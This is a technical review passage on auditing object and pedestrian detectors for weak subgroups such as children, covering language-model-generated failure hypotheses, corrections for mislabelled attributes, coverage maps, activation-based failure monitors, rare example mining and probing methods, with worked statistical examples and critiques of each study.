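*HiBug2* (Chen, Zhao and Xu, 2025) chooses attributes before grouping the data, whereas clustering forms groups first and interprets them later. It uses GPT to propose attributes that could matter, such as visibility, background clutter and image sharpness, and to list possible values, or tags, for each. GPT then tags the data, and a search program looks for combinations of tags on which the model does badly.

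The number of combinations grows quickly, but adding a tag never makes a group larger, so once a group has fewer than ten members, the program can ignore all narrower versions of it. This and related shortcuts made the search about 510 times faster than checking every combination of four attributes. The program cannot use a similar shortcut for performance, because a group with ordinary results may contain a smaller one with terrible results.

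Chen and colleagues tested four detectors on cars and pedestrians in 2,481 images from KITTI, a set of German driving recordings. They called a group weak if its average overlap between predicted and real boxes was at least 0.2 below the overall average. When they defined groups by combinations of three attributes, they found 2,014 to 4,808 weak groups per detector.

Those numbers probably include many groups that did badly by chance. In a group of ten people with a true miss rate of 24%, the detector has a 7% chance of missing five or more. Among 10,000 groups of that size, about 670 would appear at least 20 points worse than average, even if the detector treated all of them equally. The search has no significance test to remove such groups.

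Many of the groups are also different descriptions of the same problem. Chen and colleagues showed this with a classifier that did badly on white, sitting teddy bears. After they trained it on 20 more pictures of such bears, its accuracy on that group rose from 50% to 87.5%. Accuracy also rose from 84.0% to 86.2% on weak groups that shared one of the two tags, but fell from 82.9% to 79.1% on those that shared neither.

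The four detectors had much the same weaknesses. On average, their worst tenths of groups overlapped by 86%. Chen and colleagues conclude that some objects are inherently difficult to detect. That is plausible, but all four detectors were run on the same images, so a few difficult people or cars could account for much of the agreement.

The most interesting experiment for early warning tested groups that the search had not found. The researchers listed suspected weak groups by taking known ones and replacing one tag with the most similar alternative. A detector's average performance on these groups was 64.6% below its overall performance, compared with 18.0% below for groups that GPT suggested without any information about the detector. A tester could use such a list to decide what to film next, but would still need labelled examples to confirm each suspicion.

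### Hypotheses from a language model

Tags describe relations between objects poorly. For example, the tags "bicycle" and "partly hidden" do not specify whether a person, a car or a tree is hiding the bicycle. *GH-ESD* therefore uses whole phrases, such as "bicycle partially occluded by a person".

Most of these hypotheses come from Gemini 2.5 Pro, a language model that is given a short description of the task and lists situations where a detector might fail. For the others, a vision-language model describes regions in a sample of images from the data, and the language model turns recurring features into hypotheses.

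A smaller vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, then looks at each object and answers whether it fits the phrase. The method uses the raw scores z that the model gives to the words "yes" and "no" before it picks one:

c = exp(z_yes) / (exp(z_yes) + exp(z_no))

If "yes" scores 2 and "no" scores 0, the match c is 0.88. The method discards objects with a match of 0.5 or less and sorts the rest. It then moves a window along the sorted list and fits a line relating match to error within each window. If the steepest line's slope is above 0.2, the hypothesis counts as a real weakness.

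The reasoning is that errors should become more common as objects fit the phrase better. But the test detects some weaknesses better than others. Suppose the match scores for "child" are well calibrated, so that 60% of the people with a score of 0.6 are children. If the detector misses 44% of children and 24% of adults, the expected miss rate is 24% plus 20 percentage points times the score. The slope is exactly 0.2, so this gap, one of the largest known in pedestrian detection, would narrowly fail the test.

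It probably would pass, because the method keeps only the steepest line, and some lines are steep by chance. If five people have matches of 0.90, 0.92, 0.94, 0.96 and 0.98, and the detector misses only the last, the slope is 10, or 50 times the threshold. A phrase unrelated to the detector's errors could pass in the same way. The researchers also tried requiring a rank correlation of at least 0.5 with a significance test, which worked about as well on their benchmark and would be safer for an audit.

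#### A benchmark of real errors

To test the method, the researchers built a benchmark from about 12,000 images from COCO, KITTI and a face dataset. They ran four detectors on the images and collected all the misses and false alarms. Three experienced computer vision researchers studied these errors and defined 21 weak groups, such as missed baby faces and dumpsters mistaken for trucks. Annotators then spent 1,500 hours deciding which objects belonged to each group.

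The main score is again precision-at-10, here measured against the expert-defined groups. The table also gives precision-at-5 and precision-at-20.

| Method | Top 5 | Top 10 | Top 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FACTS (clusters whole images) | 0.35 | 0.28 | 0.20 |
| HiBug (an earlier tagging method) | 0.34 | 0.31 | 0.26 |
| HiBug2 with GPT-5.2 | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.53 |
| HiBug2 with Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.77 | 0.63 | 0.52 |
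| *GH-ESD* | 0.78 | 0.73 | 0.66 |

The new method scores 0.10 higher than HiBug2 for the top ten but only 0.01 higher for the top five when both use Gemini. For misses alone, the top-ten scores are 0.79 for the new method and 0.72 for HiBug2. The low score for clustering doesn't measure how well tools that cluster regions work, because the researchers gave FACTS whole images and marked an image as wrong if it contained any error.

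The language model's guesses based only on the task description scored 0.62, hypotheses based on the data scored 0.21, and the two together scored 0.73. The model could therefore list most of the detectors' weaknesses without any information about those detectors. Perhaps an experienced engineer could do the same in an afternoon, but the study did not test this.

A high score doesn't guarantee a correct explanation either. For people missed inside cars, the only group about whole people, the best-matching hypothesis was "out of focus person", which scored 0.9. Nine of the ten top-ranked people were in the group, but a developer who trusted the description would have collected blurred photographs. The explanation was correct for missed baby faces, where "baby faces" scored 1.0.

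#### What the benchmark removes

In the last step of building the benchmark, the researchers replaced the detectors' predictions for every object outside the 21 groups with the correct answers, so that no method would lose credit for finding a real weakness that the experts had not listed. The remaining errors are real, which is an improvement on benchmarks with planted weaknesses, but the perfect predictions outside the groups are artificial.

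Suppose children are one of the groups. On a real street, the detector misses 44% of children and 24% of adults, and an audit has to find that difference. After the replacement, the miss rate for adults outside the defined groups would be zero, so the usual sample-size formula would give about 10 people per group instead of 85.

The replacement also makes false hypotheses easy to reject. If a phrase describes objects outside the defined groups, those objects no longer have any errors, so no slope can appear by chance. The benchmark therefore can't measure how often the trend test would give false alarms on an untouched detector. It also favours weaknesses that people can put into words, since experts had to name every group.

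The researchers used one of their findings to repair a detector. Training with extra weight on bicycles partly hidden by people raised average precision for bicycles from 27.2% to 33.6%, while ordinary further training raised it to 28.6%. But they used a learning rate five times higher for the weighted training, which may account for some of the difference.

### Correcting for wrong labels

A language model or CLIP will mislabel some pedestrians when deciding who is a child. Chen and colleagues argue that a few mistakes hardly change a group's average, which is true for a common attribute. But when children are rare in the data, mislabelling even a small share of the adults can leave the "child" group with more adults than children.

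In *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions*, Gannamaneni, Rao and colleagues (2025) crop each pedestrian from the image and use CLIP to classify the crop by attributes such as age (young or adult) and clothing (dark or bright). A search program then ranks the subgroups defined by one or two attributes according to their error rate and size.

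To correct for wrong labels, let a be the miss rate among people labelled "child" and b the miss rate among those labelled "adult". Let p be the share of people labelled "child" who are children, and q the share of people labelled "adult" who are adults. If the true miss rates are c for children and d for adults, then

a = p·c + (1 − p)·d

b = (1 − q)·c + q·d

Solving these for the children's miss rate gives

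c = [q·a − (1 − p)·b] / (p + q − 1)

Suppose half of the people labelled "child" are children, 1% of those labelled "adult" are children, and the true miss rates are 44% for children and 24% for adults. The observed rates are then a = 34% and b = 24.2%, so the gap shrinks from 20 points to 9.8. The formula gives (0.99 × 34 − 0.5 × 24.2) / 0.49 = 21.56 / 0.49 = 44%, the true miss rate for children.

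The correction is attractive because people only have to check a sample of the labels. Gannamaneni and colleagues checked 60 pedestrians for each value of each attribute. But the correction also magnifies random error. With 100 pedestrians labelled "child", half of them correctly, the corrected miss rate has a margin of error of about plus or minus 19 points. With 50 children labelled by hand, the margin would be 14 points. The sample of 60 adds uncertainty too. If the estimate of p from that sample were 0.4 instead of 0.5, the corrected miss rate would be 49%.

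When p + q is close to 1, the labels contain almost no information and the formula divides by nearly zero, so the researchers discard those results.

#### When the labeller and the detector fail together

The formula also assumes that the detector misses children equally often whether or not CLIP recognised them as children. This is doubtful, since darkness, distance and obstructions make children harder for both models to recognise.

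Suppose CLIP recognises half of the children, and the detector misses 30% of those but 58% of the others. The true miss rate for all children is still 44%. The observed rates are now 27% and 24.3%, and the formula returns about 30%. This is roughly the miss rate for the children CLIP recognises, so the gap between children and adults appears to be 6 points instead of 20.

Gannamaneni and colleagues derive extra terms that would correct this, but using them requires the detector's separate failure rates for correctly and wrongly labelled people. Measuring those rates takes much more human labelling, so they leave the terms out, although they found in their experiments that the assumption does not always hold.

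They could check the correction on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs with human labels for 40 attributes. They tested a classifier that often failed to recognise people wearing hats as people. Its true error rate for women in hats was 69%. The estimate from CLIP's labels was 38%, which the correction raised to 61%. The uncorrected rates were too low for all seven top-ranked groups, and the corrected rates were too high for six of them. The correction let the researchers spot weak groups, but its estimates were off by 4 to 18 points.

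#### What they found in pedestrians

The researchers then examined three models on street and railway images. They first removed pedestrians who covered few pixels, partly because CLIP labels them badly and partly because size would have dominated the results. Removing them made the findings more informative about other attributes, but probably excluded many of the children whom detectors miss.

On BDD100K, a Faster R-CNN detector had an error rate of 5.7% overall and 22.1% for pedestrians who were partly hidden but not blurry. People in dark clothing who were not blurry came next, at 21.0%. The effect of being partly hidden is credible because those labels came with the dataset. But all top five groups include "not blurry", and a detector is unlikely to do worse on sharp pictures. CLIP was right about only 48% of the people it labelled as not blurry and 71% of those it labelled as blurry.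 The formula therefore divides by 0.19, which turns an observed difference of 1 point into more than 5. Each percentage comes from 60 checks, so the true divisor could be anywhere between about 0.02 and 0.36.

On Cityscapes, the model marks the pixels that belong to people instead of drawing boxes. Its error rate was 1.5% overall and 5.9% for people labelled as dark-skinned, who appear in all five of the weakest groups. Only 55% of those labels were correct. In a dim picture, CLIP may label a light-skinned person as dark-skinned and the model may also have trouble finding that person, in which case the formula would attribute the errors to skin colour. The researchers also included images from the model's training set. These results are too weak to resolve the uncertainty about skin tone.

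The railway images are the most relevant to children. The model failed on 64% of all pedestrians and on 87% of those labelled "young", the top-ranked group. This agrees with the studies of street images, even though small figures had been removed. But only 42% of the people labelled "young" were actually young, and for young people with dark skin the published gap implies an error rate of 110%. The researchers list it as 100%, apparently after capping it. The impossible value suggests that the assumptions or the estimates of label quality were wrong for that group.

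The ranking also penalizes rare groups, even when their error rates are high. A group's score is 0.95 times its relative excess error, minus 0.05 times the ratio of people outside the group to people inside it. All pedestrians together score 0. If children make up 3% of pedestrians and have a miss rate of 44%, against 24% for adults, they score −0.87. At the same miss rates, they would have to make up nearly 7% of pedestrians to score above zero. "Young" could top the railway list partly because CLIP applied the label to a quarter of all pedestrians.

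### Why the detector's own activations have dropped out

These four methods use BLIP-2, GPT, Qwen or CLIP to describe each person, and take nothing from the detector except its errors. None of them searches the detector's activations. Like Domino, they are essentially output tests with automatically formed groups.

One practical reason for this shift is that a named attribute is easier to act on than a cluster. Another is that a description of a missed person doesn't depend on how the detector represents people. The labels can also be reused, whereas activations must be recomputed for each new detector. Chen and colleagues tag 10,000 images in about 30 minutes with 50 parallel requests, and can then check another detector on the same images in seconds.

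But none of the four studies tests this shift directly by clustering a detector's own activations person by person and comparing the result with the same clustering of CLIP or BLIP-2 embeddings. The closest evidence comes from the experiment on hat-wearing celebrities, where Gannamaneni and colleagues compared the top group from each of several older methods with the five weakest groups according to the human labels. They measured overlap as the number of images in both groups divided by the number in either. Spotlight, which searches the classifier's own last layer, scored 0.31 to 0.32, higher than Domino, which uses CLIP embeddings and scored 0.13 to 0.24. Neither came close to matching the labelled groups.

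Automatic labels save people from marking each pedestrian's age or clothing, but not from drawing the boxes.

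## Can activations warn of missed pedestrians before anyone labels the errors?

Slice discovery can't use new footage until someone has drawn boxes around the pedestrians. Two other kinds of audit can use the footage before it is labeled. A coverage check looks for images unlike those the developers have already tested, and an introspection monitor looks for activation patterns that accompanied the detector's earlier failures. Most versions of both still need labels on older images.

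### Mapping what testers have already covered

O'Brien and colleagues tested their 2022 coverage method on a simpler task than detection. Each network classified square crops of street images by whether they showed a pedestrian. The researchers trained the networks on BDD100K and treated crops from two other driving datasets, Cityscapes and JAAD, as unlabelled images from a new place.

To build the map, the researchers ran labelled test crops through a network and took the activations just before its final layer (4,096 or 1,664, depending on the network). A decision tree then sorted the crops into regions by comparing one activation at a time with a threshold, with at most ten comparisons per crop. It used the comparisons that best separated correct answers, misses and false alarms. For each region, the researchers recorded how often the network had failed and the lowest and highest value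 of each activation used to reach that region.

An unlabelled crop goes through the same comparisons and gets the failure rate of its region, or counts as unknown if its activations fall outside the recorded ranges. The predicted failure rate for the new place is

P(failure) = Σₗ P(failure | region l) × P(region l)

Suppose three regions have failure rates of 2%, 10% and 40%, and receive 50%, 30% and 10% of the new crops. The predicted overall failure rate is 1% + 3% + 4% = 8%. The remaining 10% of crops fall in none of these regions, and their failure rate is unknown, so if the regional rates still hold, the true overall rate is between 8% and 18%.

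For one network on JAAD, the method predicted failure on 10% of the crops and left another 11% unknown, which put the failure rate between 10% and 21%. The network failed on 12%. The true rate fell within the predicted bounds in all six pedestrian tests, which is a good result for a method that used no labels from the new place.

The method was worse at picking out individual errors. The researchers rejected every crop in a region where more than half of the test crops had failed. They scored the result with F1, which combines the share of accepted answers that are right with the share of right answers that are accepted. Rejection raised the score for one network, from 0.863 to 0.902 on Cityscapes and from 0.935 to 0.939 on JAAD. For the other two networks, accepting every answer scored better on both datasets.

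O'Brien and colleagues suggest that their map could show whether people from under-represented groups fall outside the tested region "before harmful failures occur". They did not test this, and no one seems to have tested it since. A test would be fairly easy, because Li and colleagues have labelled the ages of people in BDD100K and in CityPersons, which uses the Cityscapes images. Researchers could compare the shares of children and adults who fall outside the tested region, and check whether the network misses children outside it more often than children inside it.

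Even if the result were good, the method could not be applied directly to unlabelled footage, because O'Brien and colleagues cut out their pedestrians using boxes that people had drawn. A detector can supply boxes only for people it has found, so a child it missed would never be cropped and placed on the map. A tester would have to map whole images or search every part of them.

### Unfamiliar images and missed people

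A coverage warning is useful only if the pedestrian detector tends to get unfamiliar images wrong. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, tested this idea on two image classifiers and 27 sets of unfamiliar images. They simulated a perfect novelty detector, which flags every image from outside the training distribution and no others. Some sets showed kinds of object the classifier had never learned, so every answer on them was wrong. Even then, the novelty detector typically missed more than 7% of all errors, because the classifier also made errors on familiar images. It missed a larger share when the unfamiliar images were brightened, blurred or otherwise altered versions of ordinary ones.

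One of their examples shows how both kinds of mistake arise. A classifier was right on 93.7% of ordinary pictures and 80.4% of the same pictures after they were brightened. If a tester mixes equal numbers of each, a perfect novelty detector flags all the brightened pictures and none of the ordinary ones. About four out of five alarms are then false, because the classifier was right on those pictures, and the detector misses the errors on ordinary pictures, which are about a quarter of the total.

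The same two errors can occur with pedestrian groups. People in carnival costumes may look unlike anything in the training data and still be easy to detect. *FairOD* (2020) notes that outlier detectors can flag a group merely because it is a minority. Children may lie well inside the covered region yet be missed more often. Suppose one region of a map holds 970 adults and 30 children, and the model misses 24% of the adults and 44% of the children, for an overall miss rate of 24.6%. If footage from outside a school then adds 500 children to this region, the map will show full coverage and predict a miss rate of 24.6% for them, when the true rate is 44%.

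Newer methods give each image a score that estimates how common its features are in the training data, instead of classifying it as inside or outside. In *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving*, Keser, Orhan and colleagues (2025) used large general-purpose vision models to extract features from Cityscapes training images, then fitted several density models to those features. They measured the results with AUROC, the probability that a method scores a randomly chosen unfamiliar image as more unusual than a randomly chosen familiar one. Chance is 0.5 and a perfect score is 1.

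The best combination scored 0.95 on road scenes with unexpected obstacles and 1.00 on synthetic fog. A method based on distances in the features of the network under test scored 0.68 and 0.57. As with slice discovery, features from another network did better than the tested network's own, although the methods also used different density models.

To test whether unfamiliarity predicted errors, Keser and colleagues took networks trained on images of German streets and ran them on images from India. These networks assign every pixel to a class, such as road or person. Keeping only the most familiar quarter of the Indian images raised one network's average overlap with the correct regions from 43.6% to 49.4%. Familiarity therefore carried some information about errors, but gaining about 6 points meant discarding three quarters of the images. As an alarm, the best combination would have flagged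 practically every Indian image, so a tester still wouldn't have known which ones to check first.

These scores describe whole scenes. *A Graph-based Framework for Coverage Analysis in Autonomous Driving* (2026) likewise proposes embeddings of whole traffic scenes, to check whether simulated scenes cover recorded ones. Neither study measures whether a rare kind of pedestrian falls outside the training data.

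### Monitors trained on earlier failures

An introspection monitor learns from frames where the detector is known to have failed, so it doesn't have to assume that the detector is wrong whenever a frame is unfamiliar. Searching unlabelled recordings for misses is an older idea. In *Failing to Learn*, Ramanagopal, Anderson and colleagues (2017) looked for cars that a detector found in one frame but not the next, or in one camera but not the other. Their method uses no activations and can't reveal a car the detector never finds.

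LFA, the camera monitor that Keser and Knoll introduced in 2026, takes activations from all four main stages of a ResNet-50 backbone. It averages each channel over every position in the image to get one list of numbers per stage. The monitor converts these four lists to a common length and learns how much weight to give each one. A small classifier then outputs the probability that the detector missed at least one object in the frame.

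Keser and Knoll compared LFA with monitors that use only the detector's confidence scores or only the backbone's last layer. The table gives each monitor's AUROC, the probability that the monitor ranks a frame with a missed pedestrian above a frame without one.

| Detector and dataset | Confidence scores | Last layer | LFA |
|---|---|---|---|
| DETR, KITTI | 0.854 | 0.891 | 0.912 |
| Faster R-CNN, KITTI | 0.735 | 0.793 | 0.842 |
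| DETR, BDD100K | 0.798 | 0.774 | 0.805 |
| Faster R-CNN, BDD100K | 0.701 | 0.697 | 0.716 |

LFA did best in every comparison, but it beat the confidence scores by 6 to 11 points on KITTI and by only 1 or 2 points on BDD100K, the larger and more varied dataset. On BDD100K, the last layer alone did slightly worse than the confidence scores. These results weakly support the idea that activations reveal failures that the outputs don't.

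A higher AUROC doesn't guarantee fewer overlooked errors at a given alarm threshold either. With DETR on KITTI, LFA failed to flag 21% of the frames with misses, while the last-layer monitor failed to flag 6%. Keser and Knoll say that DETR's few errors on KITTI left few error frames. But if their F1 scores refer to error frames, the last-layer monitor's published results imply that at least 59% of the test frames contained a miss.

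TRIM, the LiDAR monitor by Yatbaz and colleagues, tracks the detector's activations over time. For each channel, it records the mean, standard deviation, maximum, and 5th and 95th percentiles over all positions. The best version uses two backbone layers, which gives 1,920 numbers per frame, and passes the numbers from four consecutive frames to a small network. That network predicts whether the detector has missed any road user in a corridor extending 50 metres ahead of the car and 5.5 metres to each side.

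Yatbaz and colleagues tested TRIM on 6,019 nuScenes frames, of which 918 (15.25%) contained a miss. Its AUROC was 0.704, compared with 0.686 for the same monitor on single frames, so the extra frames helped a little. When set to catch 95% of the frames with misses, it also flagged 76% of the frames without any. They recommend using it as one signal among several, which is sensible given that false-alarm rate.

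One of their baselines measured how far a frame's activations lay from those of error-free training frames, and it had an AUROC of 0.617. A monitor trained on labelled failures, using the same single-frame activations, reached 0.679. Learning from failures therefore worked better than measuring distance, though neither method was accurate. The confidence baseline scored 0.436, but it used only the highest confidence score in each frame. Yatbaz and colleagues suspect that it did worse than chance because frames with misses tend to contain more objects.

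These monitors may partly be responding to busy streets, since a frame with 20 people offers more chances for a miss than a frame with two. Neither study compares its monitor with a simple count of detected objects, which would test this.

### What happens to a rare group

None of these monitor studies reports results by pedestrian subgroup. LFA's evaluation merges pedestrians, cyclists and riders into one class called "People", and it counts a frame as an error even if the detector misses only one vehicle. TRIM's evaluation pools eight kinds of road user. Ramanagopal and colleagues studied only cars.

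A good overall score for the monitor could hide a complete failure on children, just as it could for the detector. TRIM's training set has 3,040 frames with a miss. If a child were the only missed object in 3% of them, the monitor would have about 91 examples of such misses to learn from. If it then recognised every other kind of error but none of these, it would still catch 97% of error frames.

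Summarising the activations makes a small person harder to notice. A child's box of 20 by 50 pixels covers about 0.1% of a 1,280 by 720 image, so the child contributes almost nothing to an average over all positions. Percentiles have much the same problem. A maximum can preserve a strong response to a small object, but a truck elsewhere in the frame may produce a stronger one.

Schwalbe, Wirth and Schmid (2022), in *Enabling Verification of Deep Neural Networks in Perception Tasks Using Fuzzy Logic*, attach small classifiers to a detector's activations to locate eyes, arms, wrists, legs and ankles. When these classifiers find a body part where the detector reports no person, a monitor raises an alarm at that spot. Training the monitor requires images with labelled body parts but no record of the detector's errors.

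On everyday photographs, the best versions of the monitor identified images with detector errors with an AUROC of 0.70 for EfficientDet and 0.63 for Mask R-CNN. For EfficientDet, the researchers report that the monitor can catch at least 98% of the images with errors at a precision (the share of alarms that are correct) of at least 60%. Flagging every image would probably achieve almost the same precision, because their other scores suggest that nearly 60% of the images contained an error.

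Schwalbe and colleagues also warn that rules about anatomy could lead to unfair safety guarantees. For example, someone in a wheelchair with a blanket over their legs gives the monitor fewer body parts to find. Pedestrian detectors already miss people more often when their ankles, knees or hips are hidden, so the monitor could be weakest for the same people.

### Using the warnings to choose what people label

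Developers designed most of these monitors to run in a moving car, where an alarm might hand control to the driver. A tester could also run them on recordings before release. The detector processes the footage, the monitor scores every frame, and people label the frames with the highest scores. The monitor doesn't have to run in real time, so it could also use later frames to score each one. A false alarm would waste some labelling time instead of making the car brake unnecessarily.

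Labelling is still expensive because every image needs a tight box around each object, as *Distance to Class Prototypes* (2026) notes. Annotators could work faster if they only had to look for people the detector hadn't boxed, but they would still have to search the whole frame. Labelling near-identical frames would waste much of the effort, so testers should choose one frame from each event or follow each person through the whole sequence.

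The best evidence that a detector's own features can guide this choice comes from the self-driving company Waymo. Jiang, Najibi and colleagues (2022), in *Improving the Intra-class Long-tail in 3D Detection via Rare Example Mining*, trained a LiDAR detector on a tenth of the labelled data and treated the rest as unlabelled. For each object the detector found, they took the activations inside its box, compressed them and estimated how common they were:

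rareness = −log p(activations)

In labelled data, the detector missed objects with high rareness scores more often than those with low scores. The researchers then used the scores to choose 1,268 vehicle tracks for people to label. Each track follows one vehicle through a recording. Although the researchers had not set the method to select large vehicles, those longer than 7 metres made up 30.6% of the chosen tracks, compared with 2.6% of tracks chosen at random.

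Choosing tracks by predicted box size, a simpler method, worked about as well for large vehicles. After retraining, the detector's average precision on them was 0.50 with that method and 0.48 with tracks chosen by rareness. Rareness helped more with ordinary vehicles. The study reports no comparable results for pedestrians, but an audit for missed children should compare rareness with a simple rule based on pixel height.

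Jiang and colleagues' method can score only detected objects, so a child the detector never finds gets no score. Labelling entire tracks reduces this problem, because annotators can start from one detection and find all the frames where the detector missed the same child.

They aimed to improve training, which calls for different cases than testing does. They distinguish rare objects, where more data should help, from hard ones that are far away or mostly hidden. One version of their method drops objects that return 200 or fewer laser points or are at least 50 metres away. That may be reasonable when choosing training data, but a child returns fewer points than an adult at the same distance, so the filter is more likely to drop children. An audit should not discard them because they are hard to detect.

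*Fault-Tolerant Evaluation for Sample-Efficient Model Performance Estimators* (2026) also distinguishes active learning, which selects cases to improve a model, from active testing, which selects cases to measure its performance accurately with few labels. It describes AcTracer, an active-testing method that selects cases using both intermediate representations and confidence scores. *Streamlining the Development of Active Learning Methods in Real-World Object Detection* (Kassem Sbeyti and Klein, 2025) uses object features to choose representative validation sets, but its method needs labelled crops, so it can't be used to decide what to label first.

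#### How many frames must people check?

The saving depends heavily on how rare the failure is. Let π be the share of frames with a miss, R the share of those frames that the monitor flags, and F the share of all other frames that it flags. The precision of the alarms is

πR / [πR + (1 − π)F]

Suppose testers run a monitor with TRIM's published error rates on 100,000 frames. As in the TRIM test, 15.25% of the frames contain at least one miss. Assume 0.5% contain a missed child and, optimistically, that the monitor flags those frames as reliably as other frames with misses.

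| Error frames caught | Frames flagged | Frames labelled per frame with any miss | Frames labelled per frame with a missed child |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice, no monitor | – | 6.6 | 200 |
| 50% | 27,900 | 3.7 | 112 |
| 80% | 54,700 | 4.5 | 137 |
| 95% | 78,800 | 5.4 | 166 |

At the 50% setting, more than a quarter of the alarms are for real misses, but fewer than 1 in 100 are for a missed child. Finding 50 frames with missed children would require labelling about 5,600 frames instead of 10,000, which at two minutes per frame would take 186 hours instead of 333. For one alarm in ten to be for a missed child, the monitor would have to catch half of the frames with a missed child while flagging only about 2.3% of the other frames.

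Testers who only want to measure the gap between children and adults need about 50 children, found or missed, rather than 50 missed children. If the detector misses 44% of children, as in the study by Li and colleagues, and no frame shows more than one child, about 4,400 random frames would contain 50 children. The monitor is therefore of little use for a group that testers already know to check. It is more useful for a group nobody has thought of, because annotators may notice, for example, that several flagged frames show people in wheelchairs.

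#### Why testers also need a random sample

Flagged frames over-represent failures, so the miss rate among them is higher than the rate across all the footage. Testers can correct for this if they also label a random sample of the unflagged frames. Suppose they label all the flagged frames and one in ten of the others. The flagged frames show 60 children, of whom the detector missed 40, and the sample of unflagged frames shows 40, of whom it missed 10. Each child in the sample stands for ten in the unflagged footage, so the estimated miss rate is (40 + 100) / (60 + 400), or about 30%. Pooling the counts without this weighting would give 50 out of 100, or 50%.

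The random sample also tests the monitor. In this example, an estimated 100 of the 140 missed children were in frames it did not flag.

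## What do probes and learned features say about how a subgroup is treated?

Researchers use probes, concept embeddings and sparse autoencoders to look for the group itself in a model's activations, whereas monitors flag whole frames. Tests on X-rays and speech have found little support for the inference that a model which encodes a group also treats that group worse.

### Reading a group from the activations

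A linear probe for children takes the activations h for one pedestrian and calculates

P(child) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·h + b)))

Training adjusts only the probe's weights w and constant b, using pedestrians labelled by age group, while the detector stays fixed. The tester then tries the probe on new pedestrians and usually reports an AUROC, which here is the probability that a randomly chosen child gets a higher score than a randomly chosen adult. Accuracy would be misleading because only about 3% of labelled pedestrians are children, so a probe that always predicted "adult" would be right about 97% of the time. If the probe does better than chance, researchers call the group decodable or say that the model encodes it.

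A probe can score highly for reasons that have little to do with what the detector learned. Each position in the last stage of ResNet-50 has 2,048 activations, which is enough for a probe to almost always separate 50 children from 50 adults perfectly in its training data, even if the age labels are shuffled. The probe should therefore be tested on new people from other recordings. Otherwise, it may learn to recognise a location, such as the street outside one school, instead of age.

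Probing an untrained network is another useful check. In *FRAME*, Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026) trained probes to read patients' race from ten networks' representations of chest X-rays. The best network had a median AUROC of 0.872, while a network with random weights reached 0.659. More than two fifths of the best network's advantage over guessing was available without training the network at all.

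The probe may also be detecting something that is only correlated with the group. Four of the six X-ray collections in that study did not record race, so the researchers labelled all their patients "Other". Those collections supplied 52,038 of the 68,521 test images in that category, so a probe can do well on it by detecting where an X-ray was taken.

For children, the obvious confounder is size. In the invented example used earlier, 70% of the children and 30% of the adults are under 80 pixels tall. A rule that labels everyone under 80 pixels a child and everyone else an adult is therefore right for 70% of each group, without any network. A probe on a detector's activations should have to beat a probe given only the height of the box.

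### Information the model has but does not use

*Probing Visual Concepts*, the 2026 driving study that distinguishes perceptual from cognitive failures, avoids most confounders by using the CARLA simulator to create street scenes that differ in only one respect: whether something is present, how many there are, where it is relative to something else, or whether it faces left or right. The researchers trained linear probes on every layer of six small vision-language models, two of which are versions of the same model. All six have fewer than 4 billion parameters, because the computers in cars can't run larger models.

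*Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving* reports that linear probes could detect the presence of an object or person from the middle layers of the vision encoder through to the last layer of the language model. They could not detect orientation directly, although for nearby objects the spatial layout of the encoder's activations sometimes preserved it. Some of the models' wrong answers were cognitive failures, meaning that a probe could still recover the right answer from the activations. It is less certain that the others were perceptual failures, because a failed probe shows only that a linear classifier couldn't extract the information.

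The concepts, even simple presence, quickly became harder to read as distance increased. Comparisons of probe results for children and adults should therefore match the two groups by pixel height, as with miss rates.

A detector doesn't answer questions, but testers could make the same comparison by training a probe for "there is a person here" on the backbone and applying it where the detector missed a child. Suppose the probe responds to 60 of 100 missed children and to 20% of similar places with nobody in them. If it always responds when the information is present, and otherwise responds as often as it does to empty places, the share f of missed children whose presence the backbone recorded satisfies

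f + 0.2(1 − f) = 0.6

so f is 0.5. Changing the detection heads or the threshold might recover that half of the children. The other half would probably need a better backbone, or more training images of children. This helps developers choose a repair, but it comes after the discovery, because someone must already have found the missed children.

### Several kinds of "person" in one layer

A probe describes a concept with one set of weights, which works poorly if the network represents the concept in several ways, for example if it represents nearby and distant cars differently. *Local Concept Embeddings for Analysis of Concept Distributions* (Mikriukov, Schwalbe and Bade, 2023) therefore fits a separate set of weights to each image.

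They start with a mask that marks the pixels belonging to the concept. A layer with C channels produces C maps of activations, and the method looks for weights v₁ to v_C that make the sum

v₁·map₁ + v₂·map₂ + … + v_C·map_C

match the mask as closely as possible once it has been scaled to the size of the image. The resulting list of weights is the local concept embedding. It records which channels set the object apart from its background in that picture.

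Testers can then cluster the embeddings from many pictures. A dense cluster suggests a sub-concept, and an overlap between two concepts suggests that the network confuses them. An isolated embedding marks an example that the network represents differently from the others. In one layer of DETR, the embeddings for cars, buses and trucks overlapped. Mikriukov and colleagues note that a single concept vector averages out the smaller sub-concepts, even when it is trained on only 50 to 100 images.

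The same procedure could show whether children form their own cluster within "person" or lie at its edge. Because a human draws the masks, children the detector missed also get embeddings, unlike in methods that rely on the detector's boxes.

But the method gives one embedding per image, so a child and an adult walking together would share one. Mikriukov and colleagues accepted this because separate masks for every object take more computation. The embedding also depends on the background, so the embeddings of children could group by street instead of separating from those of adults.

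Small figures cause another problem. For an image of 1,280 by 720 pixels, the last stage of ResNet-50 has about 900 positions but 2,048 channels. With one weight per channel, there are more weights than positions, so many different sets of weights can reproduce the same mask, and two similar children could get dissimilar embeddings. An earlier stage, with more positions and fewer channels, would be safer.

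The procedure also doesn't use the detector's errors. If children form a separate cluster, the detector represents them differently, but it may still detect them as often as other pedestrians.

### Features nobody chose in advance

Sparse autoencoders don't need a mask or a named concept. The version introduced earlier keeps most features inactive with a penalty of strength λ. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe a common newer version that drops the penalty and allows only K features to be active at once:

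f(x) = ReLU(TopK(W₁(x − c) + b))

x̂ = W₂ f(x) + d

As before, x is the vector of activations, f(x) is the list of features and x̂ is the reconstruction. The matrices W₁ and W₂ and the constants b, c and d are learned in training. TopK keeps the K largest values and sets the rest to zero, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero.

Peng and colleagues argue that these features are better for discovering unknown concepts than for detecting known ones. They cite an evaluation on 113 yes-or-no tasks about text, in which classifiers trained on the features did no better than classifiers trained directly on the activations, even when examples were scarce or one answer was rare. They attribute this to the reconstruction containing less information than the original activations. By that reasoning, a tester checking whether a detector encodes children should use an ordinary probe.

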